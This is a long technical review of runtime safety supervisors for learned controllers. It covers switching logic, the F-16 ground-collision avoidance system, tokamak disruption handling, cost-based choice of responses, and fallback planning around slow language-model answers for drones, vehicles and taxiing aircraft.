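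Suppose the vehicle is following a car that moves at 15 m/s, while its learned controller commands 20 m/s. The backup brakes when the leftover stopping distance is about to reach zero. If control returned at a leftover distance of 0.5 m, the learned controller would use that up in 0.1 s, or one cycle, and the backup would brake again, which is another form of chattering. If control returned only at 10 m, the learned controller would have two seconds before the next intervention. Separate thresholds for leaving and returning, called hysteresis, therefore reduce the switching, but they don't stop the learned controller from repeating the same mistake.

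A minimum time between changes has a similar effect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang set theirs at 8 s because a full loop of measuring, deciding and carrying out a change takes about 7 s. With a shorter interval, an agent could act again before the effect of the last change appeared in its data, and overshoot. Their rule limits changes to a shared setting rather than switches between controllers, but the same reasoning applies. The experiment provides little evidence of how well the rule works, because the rule accounted for only 11 of 548 rejections and the capacity limit accounted for the rest.

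A supervisor should apply such a minimum time only to returning control. If it had to wait 8 s before switching to the backup again, a vehicle at 20 m/s would travel 160 m without protection.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses one method to decide when to switch to the safer controller and another to decide when to switch back. The switch to the safer controller has to be fast, so a neural network compares the two controllers' expected speed and collision risk for the present situation only. The decision to switch back can take longer to compute because the safer controller is already driving. A search program simulates many possible futures, with sensor failures and changes in weather, traffic and road, and estimates whether switching back would be worthwhile. The estimate includes a penalty that grows with the number of switches. The penalty does not apply to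 switches to the safer controller.

In driving simulations, this method led to fewer collisions and better performance than the alternatives Luo and colleagues tested. But the score weighs speed against collision risk, so a high enough speed can outweigh some danger. The method allows designers to add a separate check that forces the switch to safety, but without that check it gives no guarantee.

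### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System follows the Simplex pattern. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. The manoeuvre is always the same, so engineers could verify it beforehand, and pilots know it from their training.

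The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not interfere, and only the third that it prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that it must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. The ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them unprotected.

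The developers needed a definition of a nuisance activation. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 s. An activation does not count as a nuisance if the aircraft would have hit the ground had the recovery started 1.5 s later, because an alert pilot would have pulled up before then. For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller safety margins, which causes fewer unwanted activations but protects less.

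Air Combat Command, the US Air Force command responsible for its fighters, reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. This is strong evidence that the system works, though a true failure rate of up to about 0.2% is still compatible with it. By 2016, the Air Force had installed the software on more than 600 F-16s.

Counts of the system's rescues differ slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, now gives at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), which also reports that Israel will install the system on its own F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Each rescue is counted on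 the judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two incidents the pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but it still credited the system with saving their lives.

None of these counts includes nuisance activations, so they do not measure how often the system takes control unnecessarily. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the ground collisions that account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities. The number of rescues cannot confirm this estimate without a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent.

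The F-16's record is the best operational evidence for automatic handover, but the nominal controller there is a pilot, who normally stays well clear of the ground and needs the backup only after a rare lapse. A badly trained controller might approach the safety limit on every run, and its backup would have to work in a wider range of conditions than the F-16's has.

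## Choosing the response by severity

The F-16's collision-avoidance system always performs the same pull-up, so the only decision is when to start it. Most supervisors have several possible responses, from lowering the speed limit to making an emergency stop, and need a rule for choosing among them.

### More than a score

Severity combines the probability of a critical state, the size of the harm, the time left and the reversibility of the response, so the monitor's score alone is not enough to choose a response. Suppose the braking vehicle's monitor estimates a 10% chance of hitting an object ahead. The right response depends on whether the object is an empty box or a child, and on whether it is three seconds away or one. It also depends on what happens if the alarm is false. Slowing down delays the vehicle by a few seconds, whereas full braking may cause a collision with the car behind.

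Many disruption predictors recognise only that a plasma is heading for a disruption, not when it will occur. Koshizuka and Yaguchi argue that the control system needs the probability of a disruption within the time that a given response takes.

A short warning can be enough if the response is fast. *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* mentions a system on J-TEXT that predicts disruptions caused by excessive density about 40 ms ahead on average. That would be too short for the 200 ms ramp-down tested on DIII-D, but the J-TEXT system only closes a gas valve. Operators can reopen the valve after a false alarm, so the system can act on weaker evidence than a shutdown would require.

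### Five levels on TCV

*Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes a supervisor for the TCV tokamak that chooses its response to an "off-normal event" by the event's severity. These events include plasma instabilities, approaching density limits and heaters running out of energy.

1. A monitor converts measurements into discrete states, such as the size of an instability.
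2. The supervisor gives each event a danger level: no, low, medium, high or extreme. Operators set the thresholds and can change them between discharges.
3. It converts each danger level into a reaction level from 0 to 4, using a separate rule for each event.
4. A table maps the reaction levels of all events to one scenario. The five types are normal operation (0), recovery (1), backup (2), soft shutdown (3) and disruption mitigation (4).
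5. The scenario activates a list of control tasks in order of priority, and another program divides the heaters and other equipment among them.

The separate rules in step 3 account for the size of the harm. Vu and colleagues give the example of two tearing instabilities. The 4/3 mode only reduces the output of fusion neutrons, so the response never goes beyond recovery, even at extreme danger. The 2/1 mode can trigger a disruption and may require any response up to mitigation. If the 2/1 mode is at medium danger and the 4/3 mode is at low danger, the supervisor selects a backup scenario. The control system then aims microwaves at the 2/1 mode, regulates the plasma pressure and continues the preprogrammed heating.

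If there is only one scenario of each type, the highest reaction level determines the choice. This default fails when two mild events are dangerous together. For example, a locked mode at low danger becomes much more serious if the plasma is also radiating more power. Vu and colleagues therefore define the combination as a separate event with its own danger and reaction levels. The supervisor then needs no extra rules for weighing events against each other, but engineers must identify each dangerous combination in advance.

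Reaction levels 3 and 4 are irreversible. Nobody can remove injected neon from a plasma, and a partly shut-down plasma no longer matches the normal scenario. A lower danger reading during a shutdown may also result from the shutdown itself, so it is a poor reason to restore full heating.

Even a soft shutdown is risky. The density that a plasma can tolerate falls with its current, so a fast ramp-down can push the plasma into the density limit. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* that most disruptions in JET's record-breaking high-performance campaign occurred during termination. They used a learned plasma model to plan better ramp-downs for TCV. Two discharges with the old ramp-down had disrupted at about 80,000 amperes. The last four discharges with the new plans all brought the current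 below the target of 40,000 amperes, including two that started from a current 20% higher. The experiment had only nine discharges, two of which were used to fix a software fault.

### Pulse 65566

Vu and colleagues tested their supervisor in TCV pulse 65566 by steadily adding gas to push the plasma towards its density limit. The supervisor used the plasma's distance from the disruption boundary, measured with the same two quantities as in the TCV density experiment described above. It also checked the heating beam's energy use, which stayed within its limit.

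| Stage | Scenario | Heating power | Gas flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first threshold | normal | constant 0.65 MW | rises quickly |
| After the first threshold (low danger) | normal | rises towards 1.3 MW as the distance shrinks | rises more slowly |
| After the second threshold (medium danger) | recovery | maximum requested | constant |
| After the third threshold (never reached) | soft shutdown | controlled cut | controlled cut |

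The plasma disrupted before it reached the third threshold, so the soft shutdown never began. Vu and colleagues had placed that threshold far beyond the disruption boundary because they wanted to study the disruption. They also put the second threshold on the boundary, although a supervisor meant to protect the machine should act before the plasma gets there. The pulse shows that the supervisor can change scenarios during a discharge, but it did not test whether those changes prevent disruptions.

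Later experiments provide better evidence on prevention. *Controlled avoidance of disruptions in tokamaks* (Rispoli and Sozzi, 2022) reports many density-limit experiments with the TCV supervisor. These experiments used an algorithm transferred from the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade and a neural network that identifies how well the plasma is confined.

*Disruption avoidance and investigation of the H-Mode density limit in ASDEX Upgrade* (Sieglin, Maraschek and colleagues, 2023) describes a trigger with a safety margin. Near the density limit, a cold, strongly radiating region forms at the bottom of the plasma and moves upwards. When it had risen 5 cm, the control system increased the heating and reduced the gas for a set time. In one discharge, the plasma approached the limit five times and recovered each time. In another, the control system held the gas flow constant and changed the plasma's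 shape, which also worked. In earlier discharges, holding the gas flow constant without reshaping the plasma had led to a disruption, so an early trigger also needs a strong enough response.

*H-Mode density limit disruption avoidance in ASDEX Upgrade, TCV and JET* (2025) reports that continuous control to avoid these disruptions was routinely available on TCV and ASDEX Upgrade. Event-triggered responses had worked on all three machines. The radiating region moves more slowly in larger tokamaks, which should give ITER more time to respond.

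### A rule based on costs

A supervisor can also calculate the expected cost of each response and choose the cheapest. Let p be the probability that the vehicle reaches a critical state if it continues as before, and let that state cost 1,000 units. Suppose slowing down costs 5 units in delay and leaves a fifth of the risk, while a soft stop costs 50 and leaves a fiftieth. The expected costs are then

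- continue: 1000p
- slow down: 5 + 200p
- soft stop: 50 + 20p.

Continuing and slowing result in the same loss when 800p = 5, or p = 0.00625. Slowing and stopping result in the same loss when 180p = 45, or p = 0.25.

| p | Continue | Slow down | Soft stop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 5.2 | 50.02 | continue |
| 0.01 | 10 | 7 | 50.2 | slow down |
| 0.1 | 100 | 25 | 52 | slow down |
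| 0.5 | 500 | 105 | 60 | soft stop |

The rule makes alarms useful even when most of them are false. In the earlier example of a rare hazard, only 8.7% of alarms were correct. With p = 0.087, the expected loss is 87 for continuing, about 52 for a soft stop and about 22 for slowing, so the vehicle should slow down after such an alarm.

Suppose the supervisor can also make an emergency stop, which costs 150 + 20p. The fixed cost is high because hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. While there is time for a soft stop, the emergency stop costs 100 units more and is no more effective, so the supervisor never chooses it. But a soft stop at 4 m/s² needs 60 m, the same distance as full braking on the wet road, so it is too late if the obstacle is 50 m away. Suppose that at this distance slowing costs 5 + 600p and the soft stop costs 50 + 500p. The emergency stop then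 has the lowest cost when p is above 0.25. At p = 0.5, it costs 160, compared with 300 for the soft stop and 305 for slowing.

### When the costs are uncertain

Nobody knows exactly how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision. The next table shows how changing one assumption shifts the thresholds when there is still time for a soft stop.

| Assumption | Slow down above p = | Soft stop above p = |
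|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.00625 | 0.25 |
| Critical state costs 500 | 0.0125 | 0.50 |
| Critical state costs 2,000 | 0.0031 | 0.125 |
| Slowing leaves 40% of the risk | 0.0083 | 0.12 |
| Slowing leaves 10% of the risk | 0.0056 | 0.56 |
| Soft stop costs 100 before any remaining risk | 0.00625 | 0.53 |

The threshold for a soft stop is especially sensitive to how well slowing works. Engineers can measure that in tests, whereas the cost assigned to a collision is partly a value judgement. Some decisions do not depend on the exact cost. For example, slowing is the best choice for every p between 0.0125 and 0.125 if the cost of the critical state is between 500 and 2,000.

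Outside that range, designers have to choose how cautious to be. If 500 and 2,000 seem equally likely, they can use the average of 1,250, which puts the thresholds at 0.005 and 0.2. A more cautious designer would use 2,000. Errors in p matter as much as errors in the cost of the critical state, because the rule uses only the product of the two. A monitor that reports half the true probability therefore has the same effect as halving the cost of a collision.

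### Slowing a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design by the avionics company Collins Aerospace for an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A program called the contingency manager then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command is especially useful if stopping is itself a hazard, as it is on a runway.

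Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate. It also allows the monitors' uncertainty to fall, so the aircraft may not need to stop. The contingency manager considers both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest.

The monitors do not depend on the network. The preferred monitor uses satellite navigation, and the system switches to a conventional image-processing program when the satellite signal is missing or less accurate. If neither is available, the system estimates the position from acceleration measurements. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and this check helps the system recover from a temporary slow or halt command. A halt on the ground is therefore reversible, unlike a soft shutdown on TCV.

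To test the safeguard, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon, when the light was different. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents such runs as demonstrations and does not report failure rates. The engineers also generated the contingency manager from a formal specification, with a proof that it follows the specification. The proof covers the choice of command but not the accuracy of the position estimates used to make that choice.

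### Updating the risk during operation

A cost rule needs a current value of p, and *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates one from a bow-tie diagram. Safety engineers draw these diagrams to show how threats on the left can lead to a dangerous event in the middle and then to harm on the right, with barriers along each path. In the paper's driving example, the threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the way, and the dangerous event is approaching an obstacle too fast. The learned controller is the barrier before that event, and automatic emergency braking is the barrier after it.

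With r for the rate of each threat, q for the probability that the learned controller fails to handle it, and e for the probability that emergency braking also fails, the collision rate is

collision rate = (r₁q₁ + r₂q₂) × e.

The system updates these probabilities while the vehicle drives. In the simulated car, emergency braking succeeded 83% of the time with little or no rain, about 5% of the time in heavy rain, and never if the radar had failed.

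Suppose one threat appears per minute and the learned controller fails to handle 40% of threats. The collision rate is then 0.4 × 0.17, or about 0.07 per minute, in light rain and 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38 per minute, in heavy rain. The probability of a collision in the next five seconds is p = 0.006 in light rain and p = 0.031 in heavy rain. Under the original cost rule, the vehicle would just be allowed to continue in light rain but should slow down in heavy rain.

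Hartsell and colleagues compared their risk estimates with the number of collisions in 608 simulated scenes. The changing estimate fitted the data much better than a constant rate, even though they had calculated the constant rate from the same collisions, but the method overestimated the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute. Its formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the conditions are known. Engineers fix the severity of each outcome in advance.

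The risk calculation takes 0.3 ms, but the monitors that supply its inputs increased the time per cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 s. A vehicle travelling at 20 m/s therefore covers almost 4 m more before it reacts.

### Perception errors that matter

Many perception errors have no effect on safety. A car that fails to detect a parked vehicle far from its route can drive on, but it must respond if it has missed a pedestrian in its path. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPARQ, a neural network trained to distinguish such cases. SPARQ scores the safety of the planned route, given the scene and the estimated position and speed of a possibly missed object, and suggests another plan if necessary.

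To create the training data, the researchers removed a road user from the planner's view of recorded traffic scenes, then scored the resulting plan against the complete scene. The score follows a ranking of seven rules, with collision avoidance first, followed by staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. A plan may break a less important rule to satisfy a more important one, for example by exceeding the speed limit to avoid a collision.

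SPARQ runs 42 times a second, with a false-positive rate of 8.1% and a false-negative rate of 8.5%, so it accepts about one in twelve unsafe plans. That is too many for a vehicle's only safeguard. It also relies on a separate monitor to detect that an object may be missing, and the tests simulated that monitor's output. The training scores were based on pedestrians walking at a constant velocity, so SPARQ may underestimate the danger from a child who suddenly turns towards the road.

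### Fixed tables or computed costs

Engineers can inspect and test every row of a fixed table, and after an accident they can work out why the supervisor chose a response. The table also limits the available responses, whether a formula, an operator or a language model makes the choice. But the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does for the discrete supervisors described earlier. By default, TCV uses the highest level, which avoids listing every combination but may miss a dangerous one that nobody defined.

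Computed costs can adapt to rain or a failed radar without a separate row for every case, but they are harder to audit because a small error in p can change the response. They can also lead to a response that the designers would consider too risky. At p = 0.2, slowing has a cost of 45 and a soft stop 54, so the rule selects slowing and leaves a 4% chance of a critical state. If that is too high, the supervisor needs a risk limit that applies however much time the response saves. Hartsell and colleagues set such limits as a maximum acceptable rate for each class of severity. If the estimated risk exceeds its limit, the vehicle carries out a contingency plan, such as stopping.

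Ranking rules by priority avoids having to give a collision a numerical weight, but a ranking is hard to apply to small probabilities. Taken literally, a rule that puts collision avoidance above progress would stop the vehicle for a one-in-a-million risk of collision.

Adaptive estimates can also be combined with fixed tables. In *Off-normal event-detection and NTM-control for integrated disruption avoidance and scenario control*, Pau, Felici and colleagues (2020) use a learned map of JET data to estimate how close a plasma is to several kinds of disruption. That distance determines the danger level, and a fixed mapping then selects the scenario. They illustrate the same scheme with a car that can reduce its speed, steer or brake.

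For the vehicle, engineers could calculate the cost thresholds in advance and store them in a table by road condition. If slowing leaves 20% of the risk on a dry road and 40% on a wet one, the table needs only two rows, with soft-stop thresholds of 0.25 and 0.12. When the supervisor cannot determine the road condition, the cautious default is to use the lower threshold for each response, so the vehicle would slow above 0.00625 and make a soft stop above 0.12.

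## Keeping several responses possible while the supervisor decides

Even if a table or a cost rule identifies the best response, the vehicle may no longer be able to carry it out by the time the supervisor has decided. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, and can still stop or change lane. A lane change takes 2 s at constant speed, so it needs 40 m. If the supervisor takes 1.5 s to decide and the vehicle does not slow down, it will be 30 m from the obstacle, too close to do either.

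Some fallbacks are safe only in certain places. A drone that loses its vision can land in a field but not on a busy road. If the supervisor relies on a slow component, such as a language model that interprets an unusual scene, the machine has to move in a way that keeps its fallbacks available until the answer arrives.

### A fallback that works without the cameras

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) consider machines whose learned perception can suddenly fail. A drone might then still measure its speed and orientation but not its position. The terminal safe set must therefore be a region in which the remaining measurements are enough to keep the machine safe. For example, a drone that has landed in a field needs no obstacle detector.

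In every cycle, Fallback-Safe MPC computes a nominal plan and a fallback plan that meet these conditions:

- both plans begin with the same command
- the fallback plan uses only measurements that do not depend on the learned perception
- it stays within the safety limits for every disturbance and every perception error up to a stated bound
- it ends in the terminal safe set.

The plans share their first command, so the rest of the last fallback plan is still valid if the monitor raises an alarm in the next cycle, as in a predictive safety filter.

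In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. At first, its fallback was to land on the near side. It slowed down, and crossed only once it had found a fallback that reached the far side. With another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, the drone crash-landed on the road.

The safety argument requires the monitor to raise the alarm no later than the first cycle in which the perception error exceeds its bound. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold by conformal calibration, here to limit missed faults rather than false alarms. From each calibration run, they use only the novelty score at the first fault. With n runs that contain a fault and a chosen tolerance δ, the probability of missing a fault is at most

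δ + 1/(n + 1).

A total limit of 5% therefore requires at least 20 recorded faults. With fewer, the monitor could meet the limit only by raising an alarm every time.

### Taxiing into bad weather

The researchers tested the monitor and the controller together in a photorealistic flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated a taxiing aircraft's position and heading, and the weather worsened during some runs. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers used 100 runs to calibrate the monitor and another 900 for the test.

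The share of missed faults stayed below the calculated limit at every setting. Even with a limit of 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception error was within its bound. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway.

Some stops were still unnecessary because a large perception error does not always take an aircraft off the runway, but more than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have failed without the fallback. The aircraft also could not resume taxiing, because the statistical guarantee covers only the first fault in a run. An aircraft that stopped for a brief shower would therefore stay on the runway after the rain had passed.

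Later designs do return control. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that checks the nominal controller's proposals again after a recovery manoeuvre and resumes normal driving if one passes. If the system finds no acceptable plan, it brakes, but the braking does not have to pass the check required of other manoeuvres.

### Plans that share their first steps

Fallback-Safe MPC starts its fallback as soon as the monitor raises an alarm. This is unnecessary if the unfamiliar object is harmless, and the right response may depend on what the object is. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) therefore introduced AESOP, a method that adds a slower second stage.

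1. A fast detector turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with embeddings from earlier normal operation. If nothing similar is on record, it raises an alarm.
2. A large language model then considers the scene and either lets the machine continue or selects one of several fallbacks, such as landing in a field or in a car park.
3. Meanwhile, the controller keeps those fallbacks possible.

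The third step depends on how the controller plans. It computes a nominal plan and one plan for each fallback, and each fallback plan ends in its own terminal safe set. All the plans share their first command, and the fallback plans also share their first K steps, where K is the longest time the language model may take. With uⁱ for the commands of fallback plan i, the second condition is

uⁱ_k = uʲ_k for all fallbacks i and j and the first K steps k.

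The machine can therefore wait K steps before committing to one fallback. After an alarm, the controller shortens the shared part by one step each cycle. The machine usually slows down during the wait, then speeds up again if the language model detects no danger.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the problem has a solution at the start and the language model always answers within K steps, the machine never violates its limits and always has at least one fallback. If the language model selects a fallback, the machine reaches that fallback's terminal safe set at most one planning horizon plus one step after the alarm.

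The theorem assumes an exact model of the machine's motion. It does not guarantee that the detector notices the danger or that the language model chooses well. In simulated driving scenes, the small embedding model that later ran on a real drone detected only 69% of anomalies, even with an error-free list of the objects in view. A larger one detected 95%. The proof also does not cover late answers, but every fallback plan is still valid when the K steps run out, so the supervisor can then commit to one that the designers chose as the default.

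### 500 simulated emergencies

The researchers simulated 500 flights in which a drone met a dangerous anomaly at a random moment, and they allowed the language model 1.5 s to choose a landing zone.

| Controller | Plans before the answer arrives | Drone reached the chosen zone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | a path to the goal only | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, made to wait for the answer | fallback plans with no allowance for the wait | 23% |
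| AESOP | fallback plans that share the first 1.5 s | 100% |

The simulation met the theorem's assumptions, so the 100% follows from the theorem. The 23% is more informative, because it shows that keeping fallback plans achieves little if the reachable landing zones change during the wait. But it is not a fair measure of the original Fallback-Safe MPC, which would have started its fallback at the alarm.

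The 1.5 s was optimistic, because when the researchers timed two cloud models that reasoned step by step, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 s on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 s. For flights with a real drone, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo and set K to 4.3 s, which was long enough for 95% of 500 trial queries. No answer was late in the flights, but at that rate about one in 20 would be. GPT-4 would have been too slow for the real drone's planning horizon of 10 s.

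In a text-based test with anomalies that an air taxi might encounter, GPT-4 correctly identified whether a fallback was needed in 90% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo was faster but did so in only 77%. Both models are now obsolete, but designers still have to trade speed against accuracy.

### What the wait costs the vehicle

The braking vehicle can show how much speed it has to give up. Suppose it is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and must keep both stopping and changing lane possible for 1.5 s. Leaving out the reaction delay for now, steady braking at a m/s² brings it to 20 − 1.5a m/s at a distance of 30 + 1.125a metres. A lane change then needs 2 s at that speed, so

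30 + 1.125a ≥ 2(20 − 1.5a),

which gives a ≥ 2.4. The vehicle has to slow to 16.4 m/s. Keeping only the stop possible would take braking of 0.55 m/s² and leave it at 19.2 m/s, so most of the lost speed pays for the second option.

If the alarm is false and the vehicle accelerates back to 20 m/s at 2 m/s², it ends up about 6 m behind where it would otherwise have been, a loss of 0.3 s. Longer waits lose much more time.

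| Time until the answer | Steady braking needed | Speed when the answer arrives | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | none | 20.0 m/s | 40.0 m |
| 1.5 s | 2.4 m/s² | 16.4 m/s | 32.7 m |
| 3.1 s | 3.8 m/s² | 8.2 m/s | 16.3 m |
| 4.3 s | 3.7 m/s² | 4.1 m/s | 8.2 m |

With an answer time of 18.9 s, the vehicle would have to brake hard at once and then crawl at about 1.5 m/s.

Slowing down to keep an option open can also remove that option. If traffic in the next lane makes a lane change unsafe below 10 m/s, steady braking gives the supervisor at most 2.7 s to answer. Braking as hard as possible to 10 m/s and then holding that speed extends this to 3.2 s, still less than the 4.3 s the real drone needed.

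The reaction delay means the vehicle must brake harder. If 0.5 s passes before the vehicle starts to brake and the supervisor sends its query, the vehicle is already 10 m closer. Keeping both options open for 1.5 s then requires braking at 4.8 m/s², which slows the vehicle to 12.7 m/s.

The alarm must also come earlier. Without a wait or a delay, both options remain available until the vehicle is 40 m from the obstacle. With a wait of 1.5 s, the vehicle must be at least 45.3 m away when the wait begins to keep both options, even if it brakes fully during the wait.

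### Waiting for another driver

The same kind of plan is useful when the planner doesn't know what another road user intends to do. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that may or may not cut in on a highway. A reactive planner drives normally until it detects the cut-in, then makes a conservative stop. A proactive planner computes one plan for each possibility. The plans are identical until the branching time, when the planner expects to learn whether the car will cut in. In AESOP, the branching time is the deadline for the language model's answer.

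The nominal and fallback plans can differ in length. In *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026), designers can choose the nominal horizon for performance, while the contingency horizon only has to be long enough to reach a safe resting state. The longer the part the two plans share, the more it has to compromise between the possible futures.

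According to the review, methods for physical hazards usually come with formal guarantees, while methods for unfamiliar situations that the system must interpret rely heavily on testing. AESOP combines a proof for the motion with test results for its judgement of unfamiliar situations.

### Faster answers and fallbacks prepared in advance

Newer models have not removed the delay, partly because they often spend longer reasoning. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), robots directed by frontier models wait from several seconds to forty seconds between decisions. Longer reasoning improves performance in static surroundings but harms it when the surroundings are moving.

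*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off for a small harbour vessel. A model receives a camera image with up to 15 numbered paths that keep to open water, and either selects one or has the vessel hold its position. If the answer is invalid or the query times out, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator. In 40 scenes with divers, fires, people overboard or warning signs, GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 out of 1 for understanding the hazard and took 5.7 s. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 and took 59 s.

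Understanding the scene was easier than choosing a path. The best setting, a majority vote of three GPT-5 answers, chose a path that human raters considered acceptable in 68% of scenes, and each answer took about 16 s. Always holding position was acceptable in 45%, but the margins of error overlap because there were 40 scenes. In five trials on the water, an answer took about 30 s. The method assumes that the vessel starts from rest and then moves at one knot (0.5 m/s), so a wait this long is much less of a problem than it would be for a car.

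Smaller specialised models are faster. *ForkCast* (2026) predicts the outcomes of three options for a robot arm (continuing, looking again or replanning) and selects one in 1.44 s on average. The safety filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) takes about 43 ms per step in its fastest form, which fits within a 50 ms control cycle. That version directly executes a learned safe action instead of searching for one close to the nominal command.

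Another approach is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. AESOP's designers had to specify the landing zones themselves. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses models to find them during normal flight. Engineers supply a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and an image model marks matching places in the camera view. Other models list possible dangers, such as fire or nearby people. The drone stores the results and uses them when an alarm comes.

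| Task | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | before the alarm | 5.8 s |
| List possible dangers | before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Check a place against the list of dangers | after the alarm | 0.011 s |
| Plan a path | after the alarm | 1.28 s |

The slowest models no longer delay the response, but the drone plans its path only after the alarm, so a stored landing place may be out of reach by then. AESOP's shared plans could keep some of the stored places reachable. The danger check also depends heavily on the embedding model. One model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97 on invented boat scenes but only 0.73 on data from a real walking robot, where a different model reached 0.90. The stored landing places are fixed points, so the method does not yet cover moving targets such as a gap in traffic.

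### No limit on the answer time

AESOP needs an upper limit on how long the model takes to answer, which is hard to give when the model reasons at length on a small onboard computer. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) avoids this need by keeping only one fallback available, stopping. The robot follows its old plan until the last moment at which braking would still keep it clear of walls and predicted pedestrians. It then brakes, whether or not the model has answered. For the vehicle at 60 m in the earlier timing example, this deadline is the 0.83 s it had to spare.

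If an answer arrives, the robot adopts the new route only if a collision check clears it in time. A late or missing answer can therefore delay the robot but cannot keep it moving into danger, as long as the pedestrian predictions stay within their calibrated error.

In simulated missions through a building, a robot used a small language model to interpret delivery requests and signs closing corridors. When the model answered immediately, it decided wrongly in 25% of the sign missions and 37% of the deliveries. Full reasoning lowered these rates to 1% and 2%. On the robot's onboard computer, even shortened reasoning took between 26 and 93 s on average, depending on the task and the computer's other work. Late arrivals fell by up to 64% when the robot kept driving until the deadline instead of stopping as soon as the model began reasoning.

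The robot never hit a wall or a pedestrian while it was moving. But the simulated pedestrians never gave way, and they walked into the stationary robot in 23% of the main test missions. When the onboard computer ran the model and controlled the simulated robot in real time, this happened in 32% of missions.

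## Fail-safe behaviour and interventions that cause harm

Pedestrians still walked into Iqbal's simulated robot when it stood still, and stopping on a road can be far more dangerous. Suppose a vehicle stops in its lane just past a bend, and a driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s first sees it from 80 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking of 6 m/s², that driver hits it at about 22 m/s (79 km/h). If the vehicle had kept moving at 15 m/s, the same driver would have needed a gap of only 41 m to avoid it.

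### Choosing the safe state

A fail-safe machine goes to a harmless state when something fails. If stopping could cause harm, the machine must instead be fail-operational, which means it keeps running with reduced function. An aircraft must be fail-operational until it has landed, and a car must be able to steer and brake at least until it has left the traffic lane.

To choose a safe state, designers have to ask what the machine still needs in order to reach it and stay there.

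| Machine | Safe state | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Car | parked out of the way | steering, brakes and some perception until it gets there |
| Aircraft in flight | stable flight, then a landing | power, sensors and a working flight controller throughout |
| Drone | on the ground | a suitable landing place and enough battery to reach it |
| Mobile network | the previous controller | enough capacity for the present load |
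| Tokamak | no plasma current | magnets and power supplies until the current is gone |

Switching everything off is therefore safe for a parked car but not for a tokamak with a plasma still in it.

### Minimal risk conditions and the rules of 2026

Engineers call the safe state of an automated vehicle its minimal risk condition. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision when the vehicle cannot complete its trip. By June, the entry defined it as a "stable, stopped condition" that the vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. A car stopped in a busy lane might meet the later definition but not the earlier one.

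*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle that stops without assessing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end up somewhere safe. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry's standard definition to include a minimum that every such stop must meet.

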